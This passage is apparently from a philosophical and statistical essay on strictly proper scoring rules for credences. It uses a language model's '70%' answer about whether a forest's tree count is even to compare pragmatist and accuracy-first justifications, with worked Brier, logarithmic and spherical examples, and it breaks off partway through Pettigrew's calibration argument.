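# Proper scoring rules for AI credences on questions without practical stakes

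## Credences, scoring rules and questions nobody acts on

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what turns out to be true. Weather services use scoring rules to compare forecasts, and economists use them to get people to report their real beliefs. Philosophers use them to measure how close a person's opinions are to the truth, and AI researchers have begun to train language models on them. The favoured rules are the strictly proper ones, under which someone who holds a probability of 70% can expect the best grade only by saying 70%. One influential defence of strictly proper rules is that people act on probabilities, so a rule should grade a probability by the decisions it would lead to. It is much less clear how well this defence works for questions that nobody will ever act on.

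Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, use the example of whether the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods, a small protected forest near San Francisco, is even. Nobody will act on the answer. If a language model answers "70%", we can still ask whether that is a good answer and, separately, whether it is an honest one.

Taken literally, the example is flawed because Muir Woods probably has no sequoias. According to the National Park Service's *Muir Woods National Monument*, the big trees there are coast redwoods, and giant sequoias grow only on the western slope of the Sierra Nevada. Zero is even, so a well-informed model should answer close to 100%. If "sequoias" means the coast redwoods (*Sequoia sempervirens*), the answer is uncertain again, since general knowledge about forests doesn't indicate whether their number is odd or even.

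### What the 70% is a report of

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The model's "70%" is a stated credence, which may differ from the credence that guides the rest of an agent's behaviour. For example, a consultant who privately thinks 70% may say 95% to sound sure. It is less obvious that a language model has a second credence besides the stated one.

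*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence as its credence that a given answer is correct, and treats anything computed from the model's text as an estimate of that credence. Researchers disagree about whether these estimates are any good. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni (2025) suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability, which require, for instance, that the probabilities of "even" and "odd" add up to 1. It also cites Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), who would ascribe beliefs to a model only if its states meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, so a single verbal answer would not be enough.

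*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps an observer predict what they will do. For highly capable models it did, and the probabilities those models stated were fairly good measurements of the underlying beliefs. That is some reason to take the 70% as a report of a belief. But the tests used decision problems, where there is behaviour to predict, so they bear only indirectly on a tree count that guides no behaviour.

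### Proper, strictly proper and merely proper rules

A scoring rule takes a credence x and the truth value of a statement (1 if true, 0 if false) and returns a penalty, so lower is better. Many authors use rewards instead, which only reverses the signs. A rule is truth-directed if moving the credence towards the truth always lowers the penalty.

Propriety concerns the penalty an answerer should expect before knowing the truth. Someone whose real credence is p, and who reports x, expects

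p × (penalty for x if true) + (1 − p) × (penalty for x if false).

The rule is proper if, for every credence p, no report has a lower expected penalty than x = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, calls a rule merely proper when it is proper but not strictly proper, so for some credences p, a report other than p has the same expected penalty as p.

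Three strictly proper rules dominate the literature. For a single yes-or-no statement they are:

| Rule | Penalty if true | Penalty if false |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − x)² | x² |
| Logarithmic | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) |
| Spherical | 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 1 − (1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) |

The Brier rule penalizes a credence by its squared error. The logarithmic rule is harsher at the extremes, since a credence of 0 in something true brings an infinite penalty. The spherical rule treats a credence x as an arrow with coordinates (x, 1 − x), and the penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the arrow for the truth. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the Brier rule to Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952, and the spherical rule to a 1964 psychology paper by Roby.

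Suppose the model's credence that the count is even is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.30 if it reports 1. In general, a model with credence p that reports x has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when x = p.

The next table gives the expected penalties for a true credence of 0.7 under five rules. Two of them, the zero-one rule and the absolute-distance rule, are not strictly proper. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 for a credence on the right side of 0.5, 1 for a credence on the wrong side, and 0.5 for a credence of exactly 0.5. Under the absolute-distance rule, the penalty is the gap between the credence and the truth.

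| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Zero-one | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The zero-one column shows what mere propriety amounts to. Honesty costs nothing, but neither does exaggeration: 0.7, 0.9 and 1 all tie.

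Absolute distance is worse, because it rewards false certainty. An answerer with a credence of 0.7 who reports x has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4x, which falls as x rises, so the best report is 1. The same holds for any credence above one half, and for any credence below one half the best report is 0. Absolute distance has this flaw even though it is truth-directed and is probably the first measure most people would think of. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the linear score, which is absolute distance turned into a reward, is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal".

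Levinstein gives a starker example. Someone will draw a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. One person has a credence of 1/3 in each colour, and another has a credence of 0 in each, which is absurd because one of the three must come up. Whichever ball is drawn, the first person's penalty under absolute distance is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, while the second person's is only 1. Squaring the distances reverses the order, with a penalty of 2/3 for the first person and 1 for the second.

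Reporting a credence honestly does not guarantee a good score. If the redwood count turns out to be odd, a model that reported 0.7 for even gets a Brier penalty of 0.49, when reporting 0.5 would have got it 0.25. Strict propriety guarantees only that, given the model's own credence, no other report had a lower expected penalty. It does not guarantee that 0.7 was a sensible credence, and for the parity of an uncounted forest it probably was not.

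### Calibration is not accuracy

A single answer cannot show whether a credence of 70% was sensible, but many similar answers can. Credences are calibrated if about 70% of the statements given 70% are true, and likewise at other levels. Calibration is a popular measure for language models, partly because it is easy to explain, but a model can easily be calibrated with little information about the questions.

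Daoust and Côté-Bouchard illustrate this with two mushroom pickers, Bonnie and Clyde. Their garden has two toadstools, one wholesome and one not, and both pickers know that half are wholesome. Bonnie gives each toadstool a credence of 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated. Clyde gives 0.9 to the wholesome one and 0.2 to the other, so his credences don't match any frequency. But his average Brier penalty is 0.025, compared with 0.25 for Bonnie, and his credences are more useful for choosing which toadstool to eat.

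Bonnie's method is to report the base rate, the overall share of true statements, every time. To see exactly what it lacks, one can split the average Brier penalty into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973:

Brier penalty = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Computing them starts with grouping the answers by stated credence. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated credence and the share of its statements that are true, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It is large when the answerer's credences separate true statements from false ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and depends only on the questions.

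A model assigns 0.5 to each of 100 statements, of which 50 are true. Its calibration error and resolution are both zero, so its penalty of 0.25 comes entirely from uncertainty. A second model assigns 0.9 to fifty of the statements, of which 40 are true, and 0.1 to the other fifty, of which 10 are true. It is overconfident, since the shares of true statements are 0.8 and 0.2, and its calibration error is 0.01. But its resolution is 0.3², or 0.09, so its penalty is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17, much lower than the first model's.

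*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses these parts more directly as differences between scores. Replacing the second model's 0.9 and 0.1 with the true shares, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers its penalty to 0.16. The 0.01 reduction is the calibration error, and the 0.09 difference between the corrected penalty and the base-rate answerer's is the resolution. The correction required only a record of past results, not new knowledge about any statement. Zhu and Ebert make the general point about weather forecasts that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot supply resolution. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the corresponding split for proper rules in general, so the distinction is not limited to squared error.

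If the model gives a 70% chance that the number of trees is even for each of a long list of uncounted forests, and half of the numbers turn out to be even, its calibration error is 0.04 and its resolution is zero, for a penalty of 0.29. The 70% may be an honest answer, but saying 50% each time would have lowered the penalty to 0.25, and it is hard to see how anyone could do better without a count.

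### Three ways for a question to be idle

No decision depends on the answer to the sequoia question. This makes it a "no-stakes question", one on which a wrong credence does not change the outcome of any decision. Two other situations are easily confused with this one.

A question can have practical stakes even if the answerer gets nothing for answering it well. For example, a hospital may choose a patient's treatment based on a model's 70% credence, even if the model is never rewarded or penalized for it. Conversely, a developer could include the sequoia question in a training set and adjust the model according to its score. This would affect the model's later answers even though nothing practical depends on the answer to the sequoia question.

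In the other situation, nobody ever learns the truth. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard give an extreme example: the number of blades of grass in the eight largest parks of Belarus on a particular evening in 2011, divided by the number of hairs on one orangutan's left arm. No one will grade an answer to that question, and no one needs one. But a question can matter a great deal even when its answer can't be checked, as when juries convict or acquit people in cases where the facts never come out.

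The differences affect what a scoring rule can do. If no decision depends on the answer, the penalty doesn't represent a practical loss. An answerer who gains nothing from the score has no motive to care which report scores best. If the truth is never discovered, nobody can compute the actual penalty. Strict propriety still makes sense, because it concerns expected penalties, which can be calculated without knowing the answer, as in the calculation with 0.7 above.

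### Two jobs for one formula

Scoring rules also have two different uses, which Gneiting and Raftery list. The first is to elicit a credence. The grader announces the rule in advance, so an answerer who wants a low penalty has a reason to think carefully and say what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the field's origin to this use, because Brier was looking for a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. The second use is to measure how good a credence is once the grader has it, in order to rank forecasters or choose between models.

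Strict propriety is easy to justify when a scoring rule is used to elicit credences, because the answerer gains by misreporting under absolute distance and loses nothing by it under the zero-one rule. The case is harder to make when the rule is used to measure accuracy. If the credence is already known, there is no misreporting to deter, so absolute distance might be good enough. Levinstein concedes that strict propriety is hard to justify by reflecting on the notion of inaccuracy alone. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard compare the matter to marking an exam. Even a teacher who somehow knew exactly what a student knows would have several reasonable ways to mark the exam, depending for example on whether the teacher wants to discourage guessing.

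Training a language model resembles what statisticians call estimation, which means choosing the version of a model with the lowest average penalty on known cases. The penalty changes the model's credences themselves, whereas a forecaster's bonus changes only the credences the forecaster reports.

There are four competing views on whether, and why, a grader should insist on a strictly proper scoring rule. Pragmatists such as Levinstein hold that a credence's value lies in how well it guides decisions, and that averaging the losses over all the decisions one might face yields a strictly proper rule. The accuracy-first view, which the philosopher James Joyce did much to develop, holds that only closeness to the truth makes a credence good as a credence, and that the case for strictly proper rules doesn't depend on decisions. Pluralists such as Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that accuracy alone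 does not single out the strictly proper rules, so one must either value something besides accuracy, such as coherence, or accept that other rules are sometimes legitimate. The incentive-design view, most common in statistics and economics, assumes that the answerer wants to score well, which makes the score itself the stake. On this view, the rule should be strictly proper so that answerers can expect their best score only by reporting their credences honestly.

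## The pragmatist view: a credence is worth what it does for decisions

Someone with a 30% credence in rain may use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet on the weather. The further the credence is from the truth, the more of these decisions will go wrong. Pragmatists grade the credence by the expected losses from acting on it.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007), used the term "guidance value" for the value a credence has through the choices it leads someone to make. Levinstein developed the idea ten years later. Both build on a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). His method for comparing forecasters covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two acts. The pragmatist argument is essentially an interpretation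 of that overlap, in which a proper scoring rule adds up the losses from many possible decisions.

### One decision

Levinstein starts with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is x, she expects −x − 2(1 − x), or x − 2, from taking the umbrella and −4x from leaving it at home. Taking it is better when x is above 2/5. Nothing else about her credence matters for this decision, so she takes the umbrella whether x is 0.41 or 0.99.

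To turn these payoffs into a scoring rule, first reverse the signs, so that they become losses. If it rains, Alice loses at least 1 whatever she does, so she can't blame that unit on her credence. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 3 for getting wet and a loss of 2 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. (The subtraction is harmless. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, adding a constant to either half of a scoring rule doesn't change whether it is proper.) Finally, divide both losses by their sum, 5, which measures the stakes of the decision. The result is a penalty for each credence:

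| Alice's credence in rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 or less | 3/5 | 0 |
| More than 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The threshold of 2/5 has reappeared as a penalty because, in any threshold decision at q, the penalty is q for acting needlessly and 1 − q for failing to act when one should have, once the stakes are divided out.

Suppose Alice's credence is 0.7. If she acts on that or any other number above 2/5, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.12. If she acts on a number of 2/5 or less, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 3/5 = 0.42. No credence gives her a lower expected penalty than her own, but 0.5 and 1 do equally well, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one rule works the same way, with a threshold of 1/2.

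Real choices often involve more than two acts. Suppose Alice could also wear a raincoat, with a loss of 2 in rain and 0.5 on a dry day. The corresponding losses are 1 and 2 for the umbrella, and 4 and 0 for going without either. She should then go without either if her credence in rain is below 0.2, wear the raincoat if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and take the umbrella if it is above 0.6. Adding the raincoat splits one threshold decision, at 0.4 with stakes of 5, into two, at 0.2 and 0.6, with stakes of 2.5 each.

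Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that virtually any decision problem yields a proper rule, however many acts it offers. The rule penalizes a credence by the actual loss from the act that has the lowest expected loss under that credence. It is proper because no other credence could lead you to an act with a lower expected loss, as calculated from your own credence.

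### Several possible decisions

A pragmatist has no reason to prefer a credence of 0.7 to a credence of 1 when Alice faces a single decision, but does have one when she doesn't know which decision she will face.

Suppose a bookmaker will offer a forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price, q. She will buy if her credence in rain is higher than q. If she buys and it stays dry, she loses q. If she declines and it rains, she misses a gain of 1 − q. These are the penalties of a threshold decision at q.

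Suppose the price is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80 cents. This table shows what happens if Alice, whose real credence is 0.7, acts on various numbers.

| Credence she acts on | Prices at which she buys | Average penalty if it rains | Average penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 20 cents | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 20 and 50 cents | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
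| 0.9 | all three | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Now 0.9 is worse than 0.7, because it would make Alice pay 80 cents for a ticket she values at 70. Any number above 0.5 and up to 0.8 still does as well as 0.7, but that range is narrower than before, and it would shrink further with more possible prices. If the price could be any whole number of cents, she could be off by at most a cent without risking a bad purchase.

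Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates the same point with a coin that has a known 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another that pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. The second is better for any credence in heads below 1/3. At the true chance, it pays 4.6 on average and the first pays 3.8. A credence of 0.05 would lead Joshua to the same choice as 0.2. But any credence other than 0.2 would lead him to the wrong choice in some other decision, one whose threshold lies between that credence and 0.2.

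Konek uses the coin to argue that guidance value differs from another practical virtue, immunity to Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. If Joshua has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails, his credences are incoherent, and a bookmaker could exploit him. Raising both to 0.5 would protect him, but it would also put his credence in heads above 1/3, and acting on that credence would get him 3.8 instead of 4.6.

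The decisions Alice might face also differ in how much they matter. Levinstein compares a blackjack hand at a $1 table with the same hand at a $1,000 table, where the probabilities are the same but the losses are larger. He therefore weights each threshold decision by multiplying its probability by its expected stakes, W. For example, Alice might give probability 0.5 each to a decision with a threshold of 1/2 and stakes of 1, and a decision with a threshold of 2/3 and stakes of 15. Their weights are 0.5 and 7.5, so it is fifteen times as important for her credence to be on the right side of 2/3 as on the right side of 1/2. The rule is still merely proper, because the thresholds have gaps between them.

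### Schervish's theorem

The gaps disappear if the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each exact threshold then has a probability of zero, so Levinstein replaces the probability with a probability density, p(q), and defines the weight function as

m(q) = p(q) × E(W given q),

where the second factor is the expected stakes of a decision at q. Adding up the losses over all thresholds gives one penalty for when the statement is true, g₁, and another for when it is false, g₀:

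g₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − q) m(q) dq

g₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of q m(q) dq.

These formulas give the same losses as the table of ticket prices. Someone with a credence of x loses on every threshold above x if it rains, because she failed to act there, and on every threshold below x if it doesn't. By Schervish's theorem, in Levinstein's slightly simplified version, the resulting rule is always proper, and it is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere, meaning at all thresholds except perhaps a set of total length zero.

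The proof is short. Suppose Alice's credence is p but she acts on a lower number, x. Her choice changes only if the threshold, t, lies between x and p. In that case her own credence tells her to act, which has an expected penalty of (1 − p)t. Instead she does nothing, with an expected penalty of p(1 − t). The difference is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

which is positive, because t is below p. Weighting this by m and adding up over all the thresholds in between gives the total expected cost of acting on x:

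∫ from x to p of (p − t) m(t) dt.

If x is higher than p, the same reasoning gives the integral from p to x of (t − p) m(t). Neither integral can be negative, so Alice never expects to gain by departing from her own credence. If m is positive almost everywhere, both are positive whenever x differs from p, so she expects to lose something.

The condition on m holds if, for every possible threshold, Alice thinks there is some chance, however small, that she will face a decision there. If she is certain that no threshold will fall in some range, m is zero there and the numbers within that range tie. This is why questions without stakes are awkward for pragmatists.

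So far, the theorem shows that expected practical losses form a proper rule. The pragmatist also needs the converse, since otherwise there might be perfectly good strictly proper rules that have nothing to do with decisions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) proves it for smooth rules. If a rule is strictly proper, someone with credence t minimizes her expected penalty by reporting t, so at that point the slope of the expected penalty must be zero:

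t g₁′(t) + (1 − t) g₀′(t) = 0.

Rearranging this shows that g₀′(t)/t and −g₁′(t)/(1 − t) are the same number, m(t). It is positive because a strictly proper rule always penalizes a move away from the truth, and putting it into the two integrals gives back the original rule. So a smooth strictly proper rule scores credences as though they were going to guide decisions with a particular mix of thresholds and stakes, even if the grader has no decisions in mind.

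Less smooth rules need more care, although *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the technical conditions as immaterial in practice. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, gives a formula that does not require continuity. It also shows more clearly than Schervish's version that once a grader has chosen how to grade credences in true statements, propriety determines how to grade credences in false ones, apart from an added constant and a possible extra penalty for complete certainty.

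Absolute distance penalizes a credence of x by 1 − x if the statement is true and by x if it is false. The penalty for true statements can be part of a proper rule. It corresponds to a weight of m(q) = 1/(1 − q), and the matching penalty for false statements is −x − ln(1 − x), which rises slowly at first and becomes infinite at x = 1. Absolute distance rewards false certainty because its penalty of only x for false statements is too lenient on overconfidence.

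### What the three common rules assume about a life

The simplest weight function is a constant. If m(q) = 2,

g₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of 2(1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²

g₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of 2q dq = x²,

which is the Brier rule. If m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), one factor cancels in each integral:

g₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of (1/q) dq = −ln x

g₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of 1/(1 − q) dq = −ln(1 − x),

which is the logarithmic rule. The spherical rule comes from a less memorable function. The table below gives the weight of a few thresholds under each rule. Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because multiplying every penalty by the same amount makes no difference to which credences are better.

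| Rule | m(q) | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(q(1 − q)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2) | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

The Brier rule suits someone for whom every threshold is equally likely and equally important. Levinstein's example is a bet that pays $2 if a statement is true, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Someone who will face this bet can read her Brier penalty as an expected loss in dollars.

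The logarithmic rule suits someone whose important decisions have probability thresholds near 0 or 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasts into one, checked this connection numerically. It measured how far each method fell short of an ideal forecaster, first in a betting game that used the logarithmic score and then by adding up decision losses over all thresholds q, weighted by 1/(q(1 − q)). The two results agreed to four decimal places. For simple averaging in one simulated world, both were 0.0891 bits per round.

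Levinstein thinks this is roughly the right rule for whether his house will burn down in the next year. He would pay much more for insurance if his credence were 1% than if it were 0.01%. But the rule stops fitting at very low credences. There is no practical difference between a credence of one in a million and one in ten million, because in both cases he would assume that the house will survive.

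Adding up m over all thresholds gives the total expected stakes, which are 2 for the Brier and spherical rules but infinite for the logarithmic rule. Nobody's decisions have infinite total expected stakes, so a pragmatist can treat the logarithmic rule only as an approximation that holds over part of the scale.

The spherical rule gives the most weight to thresholds around one half. Levinstein suggests it for rain because his decisions about umbrellas, picnics and baseball tickets depend on whether rain is more likely than not. He doubts that he would ever act differently because his credence was above 5% rather than below it. The rule fits these decisions only loosely, since its weight at 0.05 is still about 40% of its weight at 0.5, and someone who never acts on a 5% threshold should give it no weight. A pragmatist could in principle design a rule for each question, but the three standard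 ones are much easier to work with.

### Paying for evidence

The pragmatist view can also explain how much trouble a person should take to improve her credences. If a penalty is an expected practical loss, then a piece of evidence is worth the amount by which it is expected to reduce the penalty.

In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her baseball team will win tonight. If Jake is pitching, the team has a 75% chance, and if he isn't, a 25% chance. She could look up who is pitching. Alternatively, she could try a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result of the game and otherwise reveals nothing. Her expected penalties are:

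| | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Learning who is pitching | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| A 20% chance of learning the result | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Alice should look up the pitcher under the Brier rule and try for the result under the logarithmic rule. The rules differ because the logarithmic rule gives a great deal of weight to decisions that need near-certainty, and a credence of 0.75 doesn't help with those. If Alice faces only the bet with a random price between $0 and $2, she should pay up to 6.25 cents to find out who is pitching and up to 5 cents to try for the result.

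Some comparisons have the same result under every strictly proper rule. A well-conducted poll of 5,000 voters is worth more than an equally well-conducted poll of 50, whatever the answer is used for. Free evidence never has a negative expected value, a result Levinstein takes from the statistician I. J. Good. A view that treated accuracy as valuable only for its own sake would need a further explanation of why people spend money on it.

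### What the argument takes for granted

Levinstein's argument assumes an agent who maximizes expected utility and has a single, coherent set of probabilities and a definite utility scale. He justifies coherence by pointing out that an incoherent agent is open to Dutch books. Joyce and other accuracy-first philosophers want to use scoring rules to show that credences ought to be coherent. A pragmatist who argues in Levinstein's way can't do that, because coherence is one of the premises. Levinstein also leaves open what happens to the theorem when an agent's probabilities or utilities are less definite.

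Three other assumptions keep the value of a credence separate from its side effects:

- Acts don't influence the event. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but bribing your boss may well change your chance of promotion.
- Credences don't influence the event either. This is safe for coin tosses and less safe for an athlete's confidence that she will win.
- The agent doesn't value beliefs in themselves. If Alice enjoys thinking that her colleagues are fond of her, the pleasure doesn't count.

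Levinstein adopts the last two for simplicity. Without them, the best credence to have might not be the one the evidence supports. Someone whose confidence improves her performance, for example, could gain by being overconfident.

The formulas also use the same m whether the statement is true or false, so the decisions Alice faces must not carry information about the weather. A bookmaker who has seen a good forecast will tend to charge more for tickets when it is going to rain. The price is then evidence, and Alice should use it to revise her credence before she decides. Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the subjective theory of probability, had a related worry about using bets to find out what people believe. As Schervish and colleagues recount, he saw that someone who must name betting prices may adjust them to what she thinks her opponent believes. He turned to a squared-error penalty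 partly because it involves no opponent.

It is harder to say which statement a decision is about. If Alice wouldn't bother with an umbrella in a light drizzle, then taking one is a bet on heavy rain, not just on rain, and the loss should count against her credence in heavy rain. Dividing up the possibilities differently changes which credences a loss counts against, and so changes their scores. Levinstein has no general solution. He leans towards using the finest division of possibilities that the agent can think in terms of, which makes the right score depend partly on her psychology.

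### Guidance value and curiosity

None of these assumptions involves valuing truth for its own sake. Gibbard concluded that a desire for truth couldn't support the same result.

If someone just wants to be right, we know that her way of scoring credences is truth-directed, but very little else about it. She might value every step towards the truth equally, and so score herself by absolute distance. If her credence is 0.7, she then expects that a credence of 1 would be closer to the truth, and would welcome a pill that made her certain. Most people would call this strange attitude irrational, but it is hard to accuse her of not caring about the truth.

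Guidance value does rule her attitude out. Someone who wants her credences to guide her well, and who might face a decision at any threshold, will expect any credence other than her own to serve her worse. Gibbard also worked out how much worse. If a person's credence is a and she acts on a number that differs from it by a small amount d, her expected loss is approximately

½ h′(a) d²,

where h′ plays the part of m. The square comes from two effects. A small error changes a decision only if the threshold happens to fall in the gap between the two numbers, and the probability of that is proportional to d. When the threshold does fall there, the decision is a close call, so the wrong choice costs only about d/2 on average. With m = 2 the formula gives d², exactly the extra Brier penalty for misreporting by d.

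The obvious reply is that curious people don't want to take the pill. Someone who wonders how many trees are in a forest, with no use for the answer, still seems to want the credence that fits her evidence, just as she would if something depended on it. Gibbard admitted that he couldn't say why pure curiosity should mimic guidance value in this way. His admission matters most for questions without stakes, where curiosity may be the only reason to care about the answer. Frank Arntzenius and Eric Swanson discussed his argument in the same volume, Swanson in *A Note on Gibbard's Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007). Gibbard answered them both there in *Aiming at Truth over Time*.

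## The accuracy-first view: the aim of truth is enough

Accuracy-first philosophers think a pure concern for truth can justify strictly proper rules, which Gibbard doubted. If they are right, a credence about the number of trees in a forest needs no special treatment, even when the question has no practical stakes.

Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, uses scoring rules to evaluate credences rather than to elicit them, and doubts that people choose their credences. He also discusses a principle he calls Extensionality, under which the penalty depends only on the credences and on which statements are true. Anyone who accepts it has to grade idle questions in the same way as important ones. Some philosophers object that confidence in an important truth is "more right" than equal confidence in a trivial one. Defenders of the principle reply that importance gives us a reason to want an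 accurate belief, but doesn't make the belief any more accurate. Joyce leaves it to his readers to decide whether to accept the principle.

Accuracy-first philosophers care about strict propriety largely because they want to show that credences ought to be coherent. Joshua, in Konek's example, could have a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Raising both credences to 0.5 would reduce his total Brier penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, so he could be sure of becoming more accurate. Under any additive and continuous strictly proper rule, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens. (A rule is additive if the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual credences.) This fails under absolute distance, as Levinstein's urn example showed. The argument for coherence therefore needs a reason to reject absolute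 distance, and if that reason were practical, the argument would no longer be about accuracy alone.

### Joyce's argument from immodesty

Joyce calls someone modest if, by her own credences, she expects some other specific credences to have a lower penalty. He argues from the premises that a scoring rule is defective if it makes people modest about credences that are clearly rational, and that any coherent set of credences could be rational in some circumstances.

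Joyce supports the first premise by comparing modesty to Moore's paradox, the oddity of believing "it's raining, but I don't believe it". A modest person uses her credences to estimate how good various credences are, and her best estimate is that she shouldn't rely on the ones she has. For the second premise, he points out that someone could know the objective chances of some events and nothing else that bears on them. According to David Lewis's Principal Principle, her credences should then match the chances, whatever they are.

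For example, someone who knows that a die is fair should have a credence of 5/6, or about 0.83, that it won't land on six. If the penalty were the cube of the distance from the truth, she would expect to do best with a credence of about 0.69. If the penalty were the absolute distance, she would expect to do best by being certain, for each face, that the die won't land on it. Joyce concludes that both rules are defective. Among rules that raise the distance to a fixed power, only the Brier rule passes his test.

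The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that not every credence could match a chance. Mathematical and ethical statements don't seem to have chances, and the number of trees in a forest is also an awkward case, since the trees are already there. But if Extensionality is true, Joyce's argument doesn't need every credence to match a chance. A coin with a 0.7 chance of landing heads shows that 0.7 can be a rational credence in something. A rule that applies the same formula to every statement then can't make people modest about a credence of 0.7 in a statement about trees.

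The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes another objection. Suppose a mischievous god convinces someone that a certain incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to her evidence. If she should defer to the god as she would to known chances, Joyce's reasoning implies that no other credences can be more accurate than the incoherent ones in every case. An accuracy-first philosopher can't give the natural reply, that she should defer only to coherent credences, before showing that credences ought to be coherent.

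Pérez Carballo (2023) also points out, in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, that immodesty is weaker than strict propriety. Immodesty requires only that a person's current way of scoring favour her current credences. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 can use cubed distance without expecting any other credence to do better, until new evidence moves her to, say, 0.7. To rule out cubed distance for her, we have to add either that her way of scoring should never by itself exclude a coherent credence or that only one way of scoring is correct.

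Daoust and Côté-Bouchard accept that immodesty may be good, but deny that its value comes from accuracy. Joyce rejects cubed distance because it would make rational people distrust their own credences. On the accuracy-first view, self-trust and coherence matter only insofar as they promote accuracy, but Joyce seems to treat them as good in themselves. A defender could answer that strictly proper rules best explain how rational people can trust their credences. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think this supports only the weaker conclusion that people who value rationality will use strictly proper rules.

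They also doubt that pursuing accuracy always leads to coherence. In a large lottery, someone may maximize her expected accuracy by believing of each ticket that it will lose while disbelieving that they will all lose. Those beliefs can't all be true. The example involves all-or-nothing beliefs, so it proves little about credences. But it would be circular to answer that incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent ones, because the usual proof assumes a strictly proper rule.

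### Pettigrew's argument from calibration

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered someone who will think in the same way about every yellow toadstool. He concluded that this person's best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Richard Pettigrew built an argument for strict propriety on this remark in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016).

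Pettigrew begins by assuming that the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and that inaccuracy is a kind of distance from this ideal. He then replaces each of a person's credences with the share of truths among all the statements to which she gives that credence. These are her calibrated counterparts. His main premise is that the penalty always splits into two parts:

penalty = α × (distance from her credences to their calibrated counterparts) + β × (penalty of the calibrated counterparts),

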